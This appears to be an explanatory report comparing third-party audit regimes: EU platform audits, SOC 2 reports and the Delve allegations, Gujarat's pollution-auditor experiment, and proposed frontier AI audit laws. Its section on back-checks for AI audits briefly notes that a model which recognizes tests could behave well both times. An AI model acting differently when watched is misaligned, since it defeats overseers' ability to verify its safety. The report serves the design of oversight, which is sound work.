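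The auditors had agreed on this approach, and the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised its members to withhold conclusions in many such cases. As a result, the auditors gave no conclusion on the duties that the Commission had most reason to suspect a platform of breaching. Albert thinks the unstated reason is fear of liability, since a clear opinion could later contradict the Commission's findings.

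Where auditors did give conclusions, they often used the company's own definition of compliance. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation". EY used the text of the law as its criterion and added Meta's definition if there was one. For example, the DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook defines as within 72 hours. EY could check whether Facebook met its own deadline without asking whether 72 hours was fast enough, which is another case of means–ends decoupling.

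EY's tests were also limited. To check whether Facebook confirms receipt of notices of illegal content, EY inspected a submission and saw that a confirmation went out. Holznagel contrasts this with an earlier German law on social networks, under which testers sent platforms many notices and watched how they responded. Without practical testing, auditors can miss real faults. The DSA requires very large platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user. Campaign groups had complained that Facebook's version of this option did not stay switched on, but EY did not raise the problem.

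EY examined how YouTube had scored the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but apparently did not assess the risks itself. Other auditors' recommendations were similarly limited. The law requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches a feature likely to have a critical impact. Albert notes that the auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended a clearer internal policy on when to do these assessments, so the auditors did not have to decide whether a particular launch should have had one.

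All three accounting firms also said they gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms. EY said this was because algorithms may contain biases and may not work as intended, which seems a better reason to examine them than to leave them out. The auditors have a partial defense in the Commission's rules for these audits, which require tests of algorithms only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts" and refer to the company's own benchmarks in a way that is easy to read as permission to use them. But the rules set a minimum and did not prevent auditors from doing more.

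### Four audits of the same duties

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors handled three duties concerning algorithms at YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how recommendations work | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not establish that the options worked throughout the period |
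| Show no ads based on profiling to users known to be minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in separating minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Withheld an opinion on the broader duty to protect minors |
| Allow no ad targeting by sensitive personal data | Checked that advertisers could not select such data | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility | Tested that the system blocked ads with banned keywords |

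KPMG gave TikTok negative conclusions where it admitted the limits of its evidence, while EY gave YouTube positive ones based on claims it did not support with figures. If this pattern is general, platforms get more favorable conclusions from less candid auditors. But four reports by two firms can't show that it is, and the difference may only reflect the firms' habits. Solarova and colleagues also saw only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may contain the missing figures.

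Solarova and colleagues argue that the auditing methods come from finance and suit systems that change slowly. An auditor who finds that a payment control works today can expect it to work tomorrow unless someone alters it, but a recommendation algorithm changes constantly. Auditors can't rely on a platform's own explanations either. In earlier research they cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on a video with the words "You commented on similar videos".

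They propose simulating users and recording how the platform responds. For example, a tester could open an account with an adult's stated age, use it as a 13-year-old would, and see which ads appeared. Meta shows no ads to users it identifies as minors, but a child who gives a false age is not in that group. EY's check would not have revealed which ads that child sees.

### X changes its auditor

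FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, was much more critical. The Commission had opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risk. FTI gave opinions on those duties anyway, and it was the only first-round auditor to give negative ones. According to Albert, FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the systemic risks from its recommendations, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from its use of data but failed to produce it. One of X's main policies leaves borderline posts up but limits their spread. FTI criticized X for treating this policy only as a remedy, when it could also be a source of risk.

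X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law meant, and a possible conflict between FTI's findings and the Commission's decision. For the second round of audits, published in November 2025, X hired BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group. BDO followed the group's guidance and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation, so X went from a negative opinion on its handling of systemic risk to no opinion.

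Proving that this was auditor shopping requires evidence of X's motive, and Albert's evidence is circumstantial. X had rejected FTI's advice, and BDO's silence was easy to predict because it belonged to the group. Changing auditors was also unusual, since 17 of the 19 services kept theirs.

There are innocent explanations too. FTI may have declined to continue or asked for more money. Some other EU laws require companies to change auditors periodically to protect the auditors' independence. AliExpress, the other service that switched, had no negative opinion on systemic risk to escape, because its first auditor had withheld judgment on that subject. The firms behind 17 of the first 19 audits would probably have done what BDO did, so it is hard to argue that X searched for an unusually lenient auditor.

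It is reasonable to strongly suspect X of auditor shopping, but the record does not prove it. When an auditor leaves a company listed on an American stock exchange, the company must disclose any recent disagreement with it. A similar statement from X and FTI would help settle the question. Whatever X's motive was, other auditors can see that the only firm to give negative opinions on systemic risk lost the client.

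### What the platform audits achieved

The audits made new information public. FTI documented a substantial number of problems at X, although Holznagel points out that X may simply have complied less than other platforms. FTI also showed that an auditor can set its own criteria. To judge whether X's terms and conditions were in plain language, it ran readability tests and published the benchmark it used.

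Even the weaker reports revealed how companies interpret the law. Facebook's 72-hour deadline is one example. Another is how it applies the duty to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook blocks users for 24 hours in the region concerned once they reach seven violations in a year. Holznagel considers this surprisingly generous to offenders. Now that the threshold is public, regulators and campaign groups can challenge it.

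An effect on enforcement is harder to find. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, but it bases its decisions on its own findings, and the systemic-risk part of its investigation was still open. Albert also writes that the Commission had not formally addressed the auditors' practice of withholding conclusions, so the auditors had little reason to stop.

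### How a SOC 2 report should work

No law requires a software company to have a SOC 2 report, but many business customers will not sign a contract without one. A hospital that stores records with an outside company, for example, wants assurance that the company protects them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for these reports, and under state law only a licensed accountant may issue one. A SOC 2 report contains an accountant's opinion on one company's controls, and it is supposed to give as much assurance as an audit of financial accounts. It is not a certificate, as AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki stresses in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026).

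The company describes its systems and lists its controls, such as deleting the data of customers who leave. The accountant designs tests, examines the evidence and writes the conclusions. In the more demanding Type II version, the accountant tests whether each control worked over a period of months. The company pays for the audit, and the report goes to a limited group, mainly the company's customers and business partners.

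### Competition on price and speed

Accountants were complaining about this market before anyone had publicly accused Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), published in February, describes dozens of software vendors that help companies prepare for a SOC 2 audit. Their tools can save work by automatically collecting evidence from a client's systems, so staff don't have to send dozens of screenshots. But some vendors promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, and many refer their clients to accounting firms, often small ones, in their own networks.

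Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said of the high-volume firms that "you can compare any five of their reports" and find that only the client's logo differs. Schellman competes with those firms, and the journal belongs to the AICPA, whose members lose business to cheap reports. Both therefore have an interest in criticizing the high-volume firms, although the incentives they describe are real.

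A company that needs an audit report only to close a sale gains little from a thorough audit, which costs more and may find faults. If its customers never read the report, the company has every reason to buy the cheapest audit. An accounting firm that tests carefully must then either charge more than its competitors or spend fewer hours on each audit.

The vendors add a second form of dependence. An accounting firm that gives a bad report to a client that found it independently may lose that client, but if a single vendor sent the firm all 300 of its clients and promised them quick success, the firm may lose them all. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warned accountants about contracts that make them financially dependent on a vendor or give the vendor control over their judgment or their access to evidence.

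### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software for obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar documents. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it raised $32 million in July 2025. Its main selling point was speed, which it attributed to AI.

In March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous writer who claimed to work for one of Delve's clients, accused the company of faking compliance. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) analyzes files that leaked through a publicly accessible spreadsheet, including 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type II. One oddly worded sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the 494. DeepDelver alleges that the reports differed only in the signature, a short description of the client, a network diagram and a chart of the client's main staff.

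The shared test results are more suspicious than the shared descriptions, which could have an innocent explanation. All 259 Type II reports included the conclusion that the auditor could not test the control for deleting departing customers' data because no customer had left. If each client had even a 5% chance of losing a customer during the period, the chance of none losing one would be about 1 in 590,000. All 259 reports also stated that there had been no significant changes to people or roles, and a conclusion about security incidents was missing the same word in every report.

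Some files still had blanks where the client was supposed to describe its business, but according to DeepDelver they already contained the tests, the results and the auditor's final opinion. If so, someone had written the conclusions before the auditor could have known what system it was examining. DeepDelver also alleges that audit firms signed such reports without doing independent work, and that more than 99% of Delve's recent clients had used one of two firms.

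The leaked reports are good evidence that conclusions existed in advance, but because they were drafts, they do not rule out that an accountant later tested the controls and corrected the text. Ruling that out would require the final reports and the auditors' working papers.

Other allegations depend more heavily on the word of DeepDelver, an unhappy customer. They include ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and evidence of training and background checks for employees who had undergone neither. DeepDelver also says that Delve first asked for $15,000, came down to $13,000, and dropped to $6,000 when the client mentioned a competitor. The final offer added a second type of certification and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the testing, it would have paid only $30 an hour. DeepDelver says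 the client received a vulnerability scan instead of the penetration test.

The client was also at fault. It adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them, and it said nothing when Delve's software gave its customers false answers. Many large customers never looked at the report or the client's public security page. Others asked for proof, and the client lost several deals because it had none.

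### Delve's denials and later evidence

Delve at first rejected all the main accusations. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* states that Delve does not issue reports. According to the response, Delve gathers information and provides a draft, and independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final version. The response describes overlapping language as normal because most companies adopt the same standard controls, and it describes the ready-made minutes and policies as templates that customers were supposed to edit.

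This defense explains some of the evidence, since two companies with the same control can reasonably describe it in the same words. The defense does not explain why hundreds of drafts contained identical test results, or why results appeared in drafts before the client had described its systems.

Delve's later statement was more apologetic. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve had removed some audit firms from its network and halted any automation that touched the auditors' work. These changes affect exactly the practices DeepDelver criticized, but a company might also make them to calm its customers, and Delve did not admit to fabricating anything.

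Kaushik also claimed that an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretenses, stolen internal data and used it in a smear campaign. The founders called the source "a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" in an April 3 video, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. The documents could be genuine even if they were stolen. Delve confirmed that its audit-tracking spreadsheet was real when it described the theft, but maintained that the posts quoted the data out of context.

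The evidence that followed is weaker than the leaked drafts. Development Corporate, a consultancy's blog, describes a second post by DeepDelver on March 28 that drew on screenshots and videos from an unnamed insider. The startup accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, dropped it. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced that they were moving to rival platforms. These departures show a loss of confidence but do not prove fraud.

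New audits would be more informative. If new auditors looked for the controls listed in a random sample of the old reports, the share they failed to find would show how much the original audits had missed. Delve offered its customers free audits from another auditor. One customer, Scape, said in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* that its controls existed regardless of the audit's quality, and ordered a new review.

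### The profession's response

The AICPA posted a notice that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name. It promised to act against any members who had not followed professional standards and to refer cases to state accountancy boards where appropriate. The notice contains no finding against Delve or any auditor, and Corporate Compliance Insights also stressed that the allegations were unproven. The AICPA can discipline only its members, and Delve is a software company. State boards can act against unlicensed people who sign reports, but they have no obvious authority over a vendor that leaves the signing to others.

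The most practical change was to the profession's peer reviews, in which accountants inspect one another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where the risk seems high, a reviewer should now select several files, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures. If the auditor has not adapted the reports to each client, they count as "nonconforming", which may lead to follow-up action against the firm. Delve's argument about standard language would not protect an auditor whose tests were identical for every client.

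A report copied from a template can look reasonable to someone who reads no others. SOC 2 reports are confidential, so most customers have nothing to compare theirs with, and DeepDelver could compare several only because of a leak. Platform audits are public, so Solarova and colleagues were able to notice that EY's reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical in method and conclusions. The similarity is less suspicious than it would be for unrelated companies, because Meta owns both platforms.

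Earlier peer reviews may not have been much protection. Scape wrote that its auditor, one of the two firms DeepDelver had named, had an AICPA peer review. The security research firm IANS adds in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) that companies that relied on flawed reports may themselves be liable.

### Why the two markets need different remedies

The platform auditors are mostly large firms with reputations to protect. They protected themselves by checking documents and leaving the hardest judgments to the company or the Commission, and they disclosed much of this in their reports. They evidently knew that they had checked procedures and left some risks unjudged, so fear of liability explains their conduct better than goal displacement does. Goal displacement could still develop if the practice becomes routine and new staff learn to regard a complete set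 of documents as compliance.

SOC 2 standards already clearly require an accountant to test controls independently, but many buyers want only the document, and firms compete to supply it quickly and cheaply. If the allegations about Delve are true, the auditors who signed untested reports committed fraud, which is different from goal displacement. Goal displacement better describes customers who demand a report to protect their data and then file it unread.

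Clearer criteria would help the platform audits most. The Commission could specify what an adequate risk assessment contains and tell auditors to give opinions on duties under investigation. More written standards would do little for SOC 2 reports unless someone repeats a sample of the tests.

Changing who chooses and pays the auditor could help in both markets, but to different degrees. An auditor assigned by the Commission would not risk losing X as a client, but would still face vague duties and the risk of contradicting the regulator. A SOC 2 auditor paid by the customers who rely on the report would have more reason to look for faults, if those customers cared what the auditor found. Researchers tested such a change on pollution auditors in a randomized experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

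## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence that independent selection and payment make auditors more honest comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Under a new system, about half of the 473 industrial plants no longer chose or paid their pollution auditors, and other people rechecked some of the auditors' readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants polluted less. Gujarat later adopted the new rules on choosing and paying auditors but had not introduced the rechecks by 2019.

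### Audits that cost less than the readings

In 1995, farmers sued Gujarat's government for letting factories dump waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. In response, the state's High Court required the most polluting kinds of plants to be audited yearly. Each plant in the experiment's category hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the wastewater and the chimneys, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

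Under the court's safeguards, the board had to recertify audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for filing false reports. On paper, these rules were stricter than New York City's for bias auditors, whom no agency approves.

In practice, the board considered the audit reports too inaccurate to use against polluters and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers asked the court to abolish the audits because the board did nothing with them. The court refused in 2010 and ordered that the data must not "collect dust in the archives" (quoted in a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case, 2016).

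Audits were priced so low that many auditors probably skipped readings and made up the numbers. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees to carry out. Plants that stayed under the old system during the experiment reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, so an auditor who took every reading for that fee would have lost money. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300.

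### The four changes

The researchers assigned 233 plants at random to the new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010. The other 240 stayed under the old system as a control group. The new system differed in four ways:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant from a pool of research funds. This was enough to pay for the readings and leave a modest profit.
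3. **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits. The colleges could not audit these plants themselves, so they were not competing with the auditors for business.
4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, an auditor's fee depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee was still 45,000.

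Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants. The auditors of those plants had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups.

### How false the old reports were

Under the old system, the readings auditors reported clustered just below the legal limits. For particulates, the fine dust and soot from boiler chimneys, 73% of reported readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it. In the back-checks, 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. If plants had been adjusting their equipment to just meet the limit, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster.

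Across all pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings at control plants were within the limits, compared with 56% of the back-check readings. The finding that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit comes from this 29-point difference. That is a net figure, so the true share of false passes would be higher if auditors had also reported some compliant readings as violations. Some of the difference may have arisen because plants knew when an auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls properly that day, but that would not explain why so many readings landed just under the limit.

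### What the reforms changed

The new system cut the gap between audits and back-checks by 81%, from 29 percentage points to about 5. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in back-checks of the same plants.

Pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The improvement was mostly in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, says plants cut "air and water pollutants by 28 percent", which doesn't show that the improvement was mostly in water pollution.

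The average also depends heavily on a few very dirty control plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They had good reason to keep the extreme readings in their main result, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples also gave very high readings.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made the reductions. Accurate audits were a threat mainly to these plants, because the board threatened severe penalties mainly for large violations. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. It made the same threat in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. New York's bias audits create no comparable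 threat, because the city's hiring law does not penalize a bad result.

The researchers tentatively estimated that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from lower pollution. They warned that these figures depend on several strong assumptions.

### The same auditors in both groups

The new system might have produced better reports simply by attracting more honest firms. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. If honest firms were the whole explanation, each of these firms would have reported the same way in both groups.

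Within the same audit firm, readings from plants in the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than readings from control plants. The difference across all firms was 15 points. Differences in pollution cannot explain this, because the plants in the new system were polluting less and should have passed more often. The firms' higher income cannot explain it either, because a firm could have spent the extra money on better work for both groups.

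A stricter version of this comparison subtracts the back-check reading from the auditor's reading. The result points the same way but is less certain, because fewer plants had back-checks. A difference at least that large would appear about 12% of the time by chance alone.

These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, so incompetence is a poor explanation for their false reports. They reported more honestly when they had less to lose by telling the truth and more to lose by lying.

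### When misreporting pays

A simple model, with invented numbers for illustration, shows how the reforms could have changed an auditor's choice. Misreporting pays when

chance of losing the client × value of its fees > chance of detection × penalty

The left side is the expected cost of honestly reporting a violation, and the right side is the expected cost of hiding it. Suppose an honest report gives the auditor a 50% chance of losing a client that would have paid 48,000 rupees over the next two years. The expected cost of honesty is then 24,000 rupees. If the regulator detects 2% of false reports and the penalty costs the auditor 100,000 rupees, the expected cost of lying is only 2,000 rupees.

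| Reform | Term it changes | How |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Chance of losing the client | Falls to almost zero, because the plant cannot replace the auditor |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Value of the client's fees; penalty | The plant no longer controls the fee, and a better-paid auditor loses more if the regulator bars it |
| Back-checks | Chance of detection | Rises |
| Pay for accuracy | Penalty | Rises, because inaccurate auditors earn less |

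In this example, random assignment alone would make lying unprofitable unless the plant offered a bribe of more than 2,000 rupees. Back-checks alone would raise the expected cost of lying to 20,000 rupees, if every back-check of a false reading exposed it, which is still less than the 24,000 rupees an honest auditor stands to lose. With both reforms, the bribe would have to exceed 20,000 rupees, or 40,000 if pay for accuracy added another 100,000 rupees to the penalty. In the real scheme, a firm with six assigned plants would have lost 105,000 rupees by falling from the best-paid group to the worst-paid.

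The model leaves out the money an auditor saves by not taking readings. An auditor whose flat fee did not cover the cost of taking readings would have a reason to invent them even without a bribe, so the size of the fee matters as well as its source.

The same reasoning applies to accounting firms that depend on one software vendor for their SOC 2 clients. METR depends on developers for future access to models rather than fees, so central payment would do little unless someone other than the developer also controlled access.

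### Choice and payment taken separately

Every plant in the new system received all the reforms, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. Two results offer some evidence about individual reforms. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors reported more accurately on control plants after a recent back-check. Neither result came from random assignment, so other changes at the same time could have contributed.

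Italy provides better evidence on who chooses the auditor. In 2011 the government took the choice of municipal auditors away from mayors and began to assign auditors at random. Each municipality switched when its auditor's term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) could compare those that switched early with those that switched later. Random assignment increased debt repayments by 9% and net budget surpluses by 8%. The share of auditors who lived in the municipality they audited fell from 31% to less than 1% after the reform.

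New auditors accounted for much of the effect in small municipalities. But larger municipalities, where the law allowed only auditors from the existing pool, improved too, so new auditors don't explain the whole effect. The study measures the municipalities' finances, not the accuracy of the audits, and Italian auditors also advise on budgets, which pollution auditors do not. In December 2019, the government let large municipalities choose the heads of their audit committees again.

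Credit ratings provide evidence on whether it matters who pays. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, while its rival S&P charged investors until July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P also began charging issuers, and then the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose by an average of about a fifth of a rating category, and the increase occurred only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a good rating.

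Moody's ratings provide a good comparison because general changes in the bond market would have affected both agencies, although this was not a randomized experiment. S&P may have been too harsh before, so its higher ratings were not necessarily wrong. But greater accuracy would not obviously explain why the increase was limited to the bonds where S&P had most reason to please the issuer.

Having investors pay creates a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarizes preliminary evidence that raters lean toward the result that suits the paying investor, though less so when the rated company's own investors are sophisticated. A central pool avoids both problems only if the people who run it do not care about the result. A government that wanted its AI industry to grow could pay auditors from such a pool and still prefer favorable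 audits.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission, which came only in 2015. Since then, software has assigned the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* also announced that someone would double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie found that as of 2019 board officials were still reading the reports themselves and had not sent anyone to repeat the measurements.

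No official gave a reason. 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. The state had abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts in 2018, according to *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national auditor, the CAG. In the model, leaving out back-checks keeps the chance of detection low, so even a small bribe might be enough.

The national auditor examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 and found that some of their air pollution readings did not match those from the board's inspections or the plants' automatic monitors. It concluded that missing data and the lack of public access defeated the purpose of the scheme. These findings are weak evidence about the reform because the 26 plants included refineries and power stations, unlike the small and medium-sized plants in the experiment, and the auditor did not report how large the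 mismatches were. The auditor also criticized the reports for omitting the total weight of pollution released, although the legal limits apply to concentrations.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but did not adopt them. Neither state had third-party auditors at the time, and a change could have been challenged in court.

In August 2025 the national government issued rules that require random assignment of auditors, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports. But Govindarajan's summary in *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* also lists audits that a project's own developer assigns, which could preserve some of the old conflict of interest. If an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules,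 2025* notes that nobody has to publish the audits and suggests that regulators review a random subset of them.

### What could serve as a back-check for AI?

Few conclusions about AI safety are as easy to check as the pollution readings in Gujarat. Back-checks worked there because a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later, and the instruments measured exactly what the board wanted to know.

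In an AI audit, test results come closest to the pollution readings that were rechecked in Gujarat. A second team could rerun a random sample of an auditor's tests on the same version of the model, with the same settings and access. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the team would compare rates instead of individual answers. If an auditor reported that a model gave dangerous help in 1% of attempts, and the second team got such help in 12 of 200 new attempts (6%), chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

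Back-checks would catch an auditor who invented results or skipped tests, but not a test that measures the wrong thing, because both teams would get the same misleading score. A model that recognizes tests could also behave well both times, much as a plant could run its filters for an announced visit. Records of the model's ordinary use are more like an unannounced visit, provided the developer shares them and the back-checkers choose which to read.

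Judgments are harder to repeat, because two experts can honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. A back-checker could still verify the facts behind a judgment, such as whether the auditor interviewed the people listed in the report or whether access logs match its description of the security controls.

Another method is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) in which an overseer does this at random. They did not need to plant faults in Gujarat, because pollution varied on its own. An AI regulator could arrange for an auditor to receive a model altered to help with one kind of request that it should refuse. An auditor who reported only six of ten such faults would probably fail to report many real ones too, whether through carelessness or leniency.

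The planted faults would have to be about as hard to find as real ones, or the auditor's score would be too high. The developer would also have to help prepare the altered model without warning the auditor, and a developer that chose its own auditor would have little reason to keep the secret.

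## Rules for auditing frontier AI companies

The two American audit schemes past the proposal stage both let AI companies choose their own auditors. In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law requiring audits of frontier AI companies, and the first audits are due from 2028. In September, six companies promised President Trump that they would hire outside auditors, and they have since agreed to do so by December 31. Proposed federal rules go further, mainly by having someone license the auditors or assign them to companies. None of these schemes has produced an audit yet, so most of the evidence about how they might work comes from other industries.

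### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Each must hire an independent third-party auditor every year, beginning on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Similar laws in California and New York do not require audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

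The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each company to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects the model from theft. The auditor then reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls. The governor signed a later version of the bill, but the law firms' summaries describe the same main duties.

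Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audits as a step from transparency to verification. The audits are fairly narrow, though, because the company writes most of the promises that the auditor checks. If a framework commits the company to one day of testing for each new model, an auditor can confirm that the testing took place without asking whether a day is enough. EY did much the same with Facebook's 72-hour deadline for complaints.

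To limit conflicts of interest, the law bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company can still hire a different auditor the next year, which is the same pressure that Gujarat's pollution auditors faced before the reforms.

The company must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they could leave the auditor with few working papers for anyone else to check.

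Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify the redactions. Under the engrossed text, the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get a redacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted copies held by the state from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters may have expected officials to obtain some.

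An unfavorable audit report has no automatic consequence. The attorney general can sue a company for breaking its own framework, for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company the law covers, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law doesn't appoint anyone to certify auditors or inspect their work. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but not yet for frontier AI.

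### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a two-page voluntary agreement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company sets up internal controls to monitor its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of independent directors receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

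The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on in early December. Each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they have to settle what the auditors will check. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by January 31, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

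Stan notes that auditors have no deadline for finishing. The first milestone is a signed contract, which the task force can easily count and a company can sign before anyone has examined a model.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no means of enforcing it. Trump also said he might create a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not name any members, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Such a board could inspect the auditors' work if it had the staff and authority.

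The accord could still matter. Its signatories accept that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". It will also create paid work for AI auditors a year before Illinois requires any audits.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, a House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte dated July 22, 2026. It develops an idea from the Great American AI Act, a draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated earlier. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes that draft as one of the first bipartisan attempts in Congress to deal with both frontier safety and the overriding of state AI laws. Both the bill and the draft will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

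The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of audit. Companies above a lower size threshold would need a yearly compliance audit, under wording almost identical to the Illinois law's. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed "independent verification organization". This verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are adequate, which the Illinois auditor does not have to do.

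The verifier would report at least every six months, and would send each report to the government and the company at the same time. A company that saw a draft first could press for changes before officials knew what it contained. The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it would do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then have a week to give an opinion on whether that was enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

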